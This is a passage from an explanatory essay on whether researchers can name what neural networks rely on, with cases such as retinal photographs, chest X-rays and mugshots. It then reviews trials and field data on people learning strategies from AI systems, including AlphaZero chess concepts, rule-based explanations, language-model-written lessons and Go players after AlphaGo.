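Prima Mente is Goodfire's customer, so neither company is a neutral judge, and there is little outside assessment. The trade publication GEN gives a different impression of Pleiades. It describes DNA from brain and immune cells as the predictor of Alzheimer's and stresses that the model can identify which cells a fragment came from. Both accounts could be partly right, since the length measurements Goodfire kept come from regions associated with those cells. Goodfire described its result as an early proof of concept and said tests on larger groups were under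 way.

### Sex from the retina and race from X-rays

In other cases the network is very accurate, but the names explain little of its success. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google showed that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an AUC of 0.97. Eye specialists had not known this was possible. Maps of the areas the network relied on highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, among other areas. Such maps show where the information is, but not whether the network is responding to the colour of the vessels, their width or something else.

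In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues found that a similar network gave the right answer for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. The fovea therefore seems to matter, although disease could also make the whole image harder to read.

In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues studied images that showed what influenced a network's decision about whether an eye belonged to a man or a woman. From these images they wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again in a third. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The repeated tests make it unlikely that these five differences are due to chance. However, a difference between averages can be real but too small to tell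 whether a particular eye belongs to a man or a woman, so the five differences may account for only a little of the network's accuracy.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues had less success explaining how networks identify race. In 2022 they reported that networks could identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, which doctors can't do, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. They tested the obvious explanations. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. By the formula above, that is roughly a tenth and a quarter of the networks' accuracy. The networks could still identify race when the researchers hid parts of the image, or filtered it so heavily that a person could no longer recognise it as an X-ray.

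Part of the answer may lie in how hospitals take the images. In 2024 William Lotter found that technical settings, such as how an X-ray is taken and processed, influence a network's predictions of race, and that these settings differ between groups of patients in the original data. Adjusting for them also made a diagnostic network less likely to miss disease in the groups it had served worst. Lotter thinks many factors probably contribute, so there may be no single feature to name. If the information is spread over dozens of weak cues in every part of the image, a short explanation will leave most of it out.

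### What a network saw in mugshots

The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan designed a procedure for cases in which nobody knows what to look for. Their network used a defendant's mugshot to predict whether a judge in North Carolina would jail the defendant before trial. It did surprisingly well, and race, age and other familiar properties of a face explained only part of its success.

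A second network generated realistic faces of people who don't exist, then gradually changed each face until the first network's predicted chance of jail rose or fell. This produced pairs of similar faces with very different predictions. The researchers showed these pairs to people who knew nothing about the study, let them practise guessing which face had the higher chance, and asked them to describe the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed. Other people then rated real mugshots for grooming, and the better-groomed defendants were less likely to go to jail. When the researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, people named a second property, a fuller face. Defendants with fuller faces were also less likely to go to jail.

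The second network changed each face to change the first network's prediction, so the differences that people described were directly tied to that prediction. This is an advantage over looking for properties that happen to vary with the first network's scores. Different people supplied the names and checked them. But the first network had learned more than the two named properties, since its prediction still helped to forecast the judges' decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan accounted for both ratings. They published the study in 2024 as a way to generate hypotheses, and someone could repeat the procedure to look for a third property.

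### When a good predictor is the wrong explanation

A factor named by a researcher can match a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a network predicts heart attacks by detecting calcium in the arteries, and a researcher who doesn't know this notices that its high-risk patients tend to have enlarged hearts. If calcium and heart size each predict heart attacks with an AUC of 0.75, the researcher will find that heart size recovers 100% of the network's accuracy. This finding may be useful to a doctor, but it doesn't explain how the network makes its predictions.

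The researcher could find the mistake by comparing patients whose hearts are the same size. If the network's scores still vary widely among them, it must be using something besides heart size. Editing the images would be a more direct test. The mirrored mammograms are the best example here, and they show that Mirai depends on differences between the breasts. The colorectal studies did not include such a test, but researchers could digitally replace the fat beside the tumour cells with other tissue and check whether the predicted risk falls. However, a network may respond unpredictably to images unlike any in its training data.

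A search through many candidates can also produce a good predictor by luck. Wulczyn and colleagues chose from 200 groups of images, and Goodfire had 2,478 measurements for only 81 people. Testing the predictor on new patients guards against this, and the colorectal feature has passed that test more convincingly than fragment length has. But a factor can pass the test and still predict the outcome for a different reason than the network does.

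Published cases are a poor basis for estimating how often researchers can name what a network relies on, because teams that spend months looking at heat maps and find nothing usually have no paper to write. Networks that depend mainly on one visible thing are also the easiest to explain, so they are probably over-represented. The failure to explain how networks recognise race became well known because the ability was alarming. If a network had predicted kidney disease slightly better than doctors for reasons nobody could name, researchers would probably have published its accuracy without mentioning the search. To get a success rate, researchers would have to choose a set of networks in advance and report the result for every one.

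## Trials and field data on people learning from machines

The pathologists who learned to recognise tumour cells beside fat began by studying example images. Chess researchers have taught some of the world's best players in much the same way, by showing them positions with almost no words. Other researchers have given people written rules. The practical test of each method is whether people then do better on cases they haven't seen.

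### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They started from AlphaZero's own choices instead of a list of human concepts. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated best and a clearly worse one, and recorded the network's activations after each move of both. They assumed that a concept is a direction v in the activations, and that the better line contains more of it. They then searched for the simplest direction that fits:

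minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after move t of the better and the worse line. In practice the left side has to be larger by some margin, or a v made up entirely of zeros would do. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. For plans meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added worse lines that branch off later, which gave v more conditions to meet and made an accidental fit less likely.

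This method can find directions that nobody has a word for, but it also produces many useless ones, such as ones that apply to only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the results twice. They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. They used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the test positions, trained it on some positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

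The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both filters. A concept that passes the second filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and rarely use it.

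Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts each. For each concept, they tried to solve four puzzles, saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
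| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because by the usual formula, whole-number changes that fit those counts and that average have a standard error of at least 0.32. The evidence for a real gain is therefore weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

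The trial also had no control group, so the grandmasters might have improved just as much after studying any of AlphaZero's surprising moves. The researchers did include a comparison when they taught the concepts to a network, and a network trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think this is less likely with experts, who already look for them routinely.

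Schut and colleagues showed the grandmasters only positions and continuations, without naming or defining any concept, partly because written explanations can go wrong. They tried to describe a few concepts in the paper, but warned that labels tend to oversimplify. They described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". That description would fit many positions unrelated to the concept, and a player couldn't use it to choose a move. The grandmasters' comments were mostly reactions to the ideas, such as "clever", "something new", "not natural" and "very complicated".

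Single moves were easier to explain. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is so exposed that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn there, White would be losing after that trade. Anyone with a chess engine can test this short explanation by moving the pawn back.

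The researchers found it hard to state what the positions for one concept had in common. The grandmasters only had to find AlphaZero's move, which a strong player can sometimes do by calculation without recognising the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of whether someone has learned such a concept, in which the person sees new positions and predicts where the network's concept is present.

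### Rules that people can read

Written rules have produced larger gains, but on much simpler material. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first trial in which a program met Michie's top grade. They invented a chemistry problem with the same structure as a family tree. The hidden rule matched the grandparent relation, in which a chain of exactly two links connects one item to another. The participants were 43 students who knew the programming language Prolog, and the chemical disguise kept them from recognising the rule.

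In one group, 22 people first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After they saw the rules that a program had learned, their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21 saw the rules without attempting the problem first and averaged 4.33. The second group's result is more convincing because its members had no practice on the problem and still beat the first group's unaided average by more than a standard deviation.

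The students read four lines of Prolog that would fit into one English sentence, so the result shows that people can apply a short explicit rule that they couldn't find for themselves. It provides little evidence about rules that are hard to state.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 78 students, tested whether naming a rule helps people understand it. The students read rules about family relations, answered questions about them and gave each rule a name. On the hardest rule, which defined an ancestor, students who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. But students who had to think of a name before answering did no better than those who named the rule afterwards, so a correct name seems to be a sign of understanding more than a cause of it. Students did understand rules better when they contained the familiar words "father" and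 "mother" than when the same rules used made-up symbols.

Ai and colleagues found that such rules can also do harm. Their Island Game is noughts and crosses in disguise. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced the first 15 again in rotated or mirrored form. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right, but only one group also got explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had made from a program's learned rules. The researchers defined the effect of an explanation as

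effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after learning alone

so a harmful explanation has a negative effect.

The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. The program needed two clauses to define this, but five to define a win in three moves. Ai and colleagues expect harm when a learner has to find the right rule among too many possible ones. If a rule has n clauses, each built from one of m templates with up to j conditions, and there are p terms to choose from, the number of possible rules is

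mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

With four templates, two conditions and, say, six terms, each extra clause multiplies the number by 4 × 6³ = 864. A second limit is that an explanation can't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. Counting pairs is useful because it saves the player from working through the opponent's replies.

The trials supported both limits, but only for very small games. A chess rule with a list of eight possible advantages, like one of Fable 5's motifs, would probably exceed the first limit for most people. Teaching a long rule in stages may help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), a sequence of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a method for sorting lists, according to a later review by Ai and colleagues. Merging two sorted lists needs only simple steps, such as comparing two numbers, so learners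 could master the parts first.

### Explanations written by language models

In those trials, experts had to design the explanations by hand for each task. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a 2025 study by Ai and three colleagues that nearly shares its title with the 2018 one, tested whether language models could write them instead. The task was to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the remaining suspects most evenly. If p is the smaller share, the expected information from a test is

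H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits.

A program learned this strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into English explanations. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated these explanations above the templates from the earlier trials. When the researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors, they found that several for one of the three lessons ignored the structure of the circuit and would have taught people the wrong method.

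The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. While learning, 40 had no explanations, 62 read explanations by language models, and 42 read short ones by experts. All of them got visual feedback as they learned. They then chose which test to do first in each of 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups' scores didn't differ significantly on any kind of problem.

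So neither the experts' explanations nor the language models' helped the group as a whole. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because with groups of 40 and 62 it would fail to detect a real gain of half a standard deviation about a third of the time. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those with expert explanations beat those without any by 1.08 standard deviations on circuits, while the language models' explanations made no clear difference. This subgroup finding is more a reason to run another trial than a result to rely on, because the researchers examined the subgroup only after the main analysis, along with several others, and it had fewer than 20 people per condition on average.

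Length may explain the difference. The experts stated the main decision rule briefly, while the language models wrote longer, more structured text. The grading instructions rewarded depth and detail and didn't penalise complexity, so the graders may have favoured the qualities that made the text hard to use. The models that wrote the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now out of date. Newer ones might write better lessons, but researchers would still have to test the lessons on people, because high marks from a language model didn't predict learning.

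### Step-by-step instructions for planning

Falk Lieder's research group in Germany has turned learned strategies into instructions automatically, with better results. In their experiments, people choose a route through a network of places, each of which hides a gain or loss. They can pay to reveal some values before they set off. A program learns by reinforcement which value to reveal next and when to stop. For example, if the largest gains and losses are at the ends of the routes, a good strategy is to look there first and stop after finding the best possible value.

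In 2021 Julian Skirzyński, Frederic Becker and Lieder described AI-Interpret, a method that searches for a short logical rule to describe such a strategy. It works from demonstrations of the program's decisions. If no simple rule fits all of them, it looks for a large subset that a simple rule does fit. This keeps the rule short but makes it less accurate, because it leaves out the parts of the strategy that are harder to describe. The researchers presented the rules as flowcharts, which significantly improved people's planning in three kinds of problem and helped more than training with feedback did.

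People found the flowcharts tedious to follow, so in 2022 Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues translated the rules into a series of written instructions, which people understood more easily. In a second experiment, automatically generated instructions significantly improved people's decisions when planning a road trip and choosing a mortgage.

This comes closer than the chess work to putting a machine's strategy into words that help people, but the strategies were also easier to describe. The program learned them on a model of human planning that penalizes each piece of information gathered, so they were already short and suited to people. Nobody designed AlphaZero's strategies that way. As with the students in Cui and colleagues' study, better decisions don't show that people have learned the strategy, because the instructions are meant to be used while deciding.

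### Copying a machine

People can also pick up a machine's strategy without any instructions. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a small network. Avoiding losses seems sensible but limits the score, because the most valuable links can be reached only by accepting three losses first. The best possible totals are

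avoiding losses: 10 × 200 = 2,000 points

accepting three losses: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points

A small neural network learned the second strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 of these problems.

The experiment had 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, watched and copied that player's moves, and then solved new problems on their own. They knew the earlier players' average scores but not which of them were machines. Nobody passed on written advice.

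In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy. In all 15 groups with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and nine groups kept it to the end. People who could learn directly from a machine scored about 405 points more than people in the same generation of the groups without machines. In the last generation, long after the machines had gone, the advantage was still about 229 points.

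Every problem was new, so players couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves and had to work out something general from what they saw. When the researchers asked them to describe their strategy, about 30% to 50% in each generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. These players had watched an expert solve four problems without explanation, and had put the strategy into words themselves. The others may have been unable to state it, or may not have learned it. Nobody passed the descriptions on, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have helped the six groups that lost the strategy.

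The strategy was also unusually easy to copy and state. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help and couldn't learn ones that required long, precise sequences of moves. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of problems in which avoiding losses beat a simple rule of seeking them. In chess, a rule such as "sacrifice material early" has far more exceptions, and most of the skill is in recognising them.

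### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have learned from machines for much longer than any trial lasts. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. Players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that hadn't occurred in earlier games, and the quality of those new moves improved.

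In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, attributes the improvement to the programs' creative moves. The timing makes the programs a likely cause, but it doesn't show what the players learned from them. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues also analysed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals, and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and that younger players gained more than older ones. The early-game improvement could come from memorising the programs' moves, which is easiest in the opening because the same positions recur, or from grasping a new principle about the opening.

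In 2021 Shin and two colleagues examined whether Go players gain more from seeing how a program evaluates a position than from seeing only its moves. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves, while later tools, based on programs that anyone could run, also showed the estimated chance of winning with each candidate move and the continuation the program predicted. Professionals' moves became more like the programs' mainly after these tools arrived.

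This suggests that the continuations helped, but the tools changed other things too. Players could now check any position within seconds, including their own mistakes. Nobody randomly assigned some professionals to see continuations and others to see only moves. Even if the continuations made the difference, players learned from sequences of moves with numbers attached, not from explanations in words.

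Professionals learned partly through words, which makes the data harder to interpret. Players discussed the new moves, and teachers and commentators wrote about them. One player might understand why an early corner invasion works, while another might only remember that the program recommends it. In a familiar position, both would play the same move and get the same score. The measure also favours imitation, because a program that scores moves by its own estimates gives high scores to anyone who copies a similar program.

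Researchers could change a position slightly, so that the usual reason for a move no longer holds. A player who understood the reason should choose a different move, while one who had memorised the pattern would often play the old one. Researchers could also ask players to explain their choices before seeing the program's evaluation, then test whether those explanations predict their moves in other positions. Records of professional games don't include either kind of evidence.

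### What words add

People can learn a good deal from a machine without a written account of what it knows. The network players in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment are the clearest case because they solved new problems and had a comparison group. The grandmasters may be another case. In both trials, people saw several examples chosen to illustrate the same idea and had to apply it to new ones.

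Only one of 22 students in Muggleton and colleagues' study found the pattern from examples alone. The written rule made the difference because students no longer had to search for the pattern. The rule was short, and they already knew how to read and combine its parts. The planning instructions were also short and made of familiar parts. No trial has yet shown a comparable gain from a written definition of one of AlphaZero's new concepts, which are neither short to state nor made of familiar parts.

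People may also need feedback on their decisions to benefit from an AI's explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people making decisions with AI. When participants received explanations and also learned how their decisions had turned out, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either did alone. When participants received explanations without that feedback, the two together tended to do worse than the better of them did alone. The studies differed in other ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference. A plausible reason is that people who see the outcomes can learn when to trust an explanation.

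Researchers could test whether a written explanation helps people learn a chess concept by randomly dividing strong players into three groups. The first would study positions that illustrate the concept, the second would study the same positions with a written explanation, and the third would study other surprising positions from AlphaZero's games. All three would then try new puzzles and identify the ones that involve the concept. The explanation would have to be more specific than a phrase about manoeuvres across the whole board, and nobody has written one yet.
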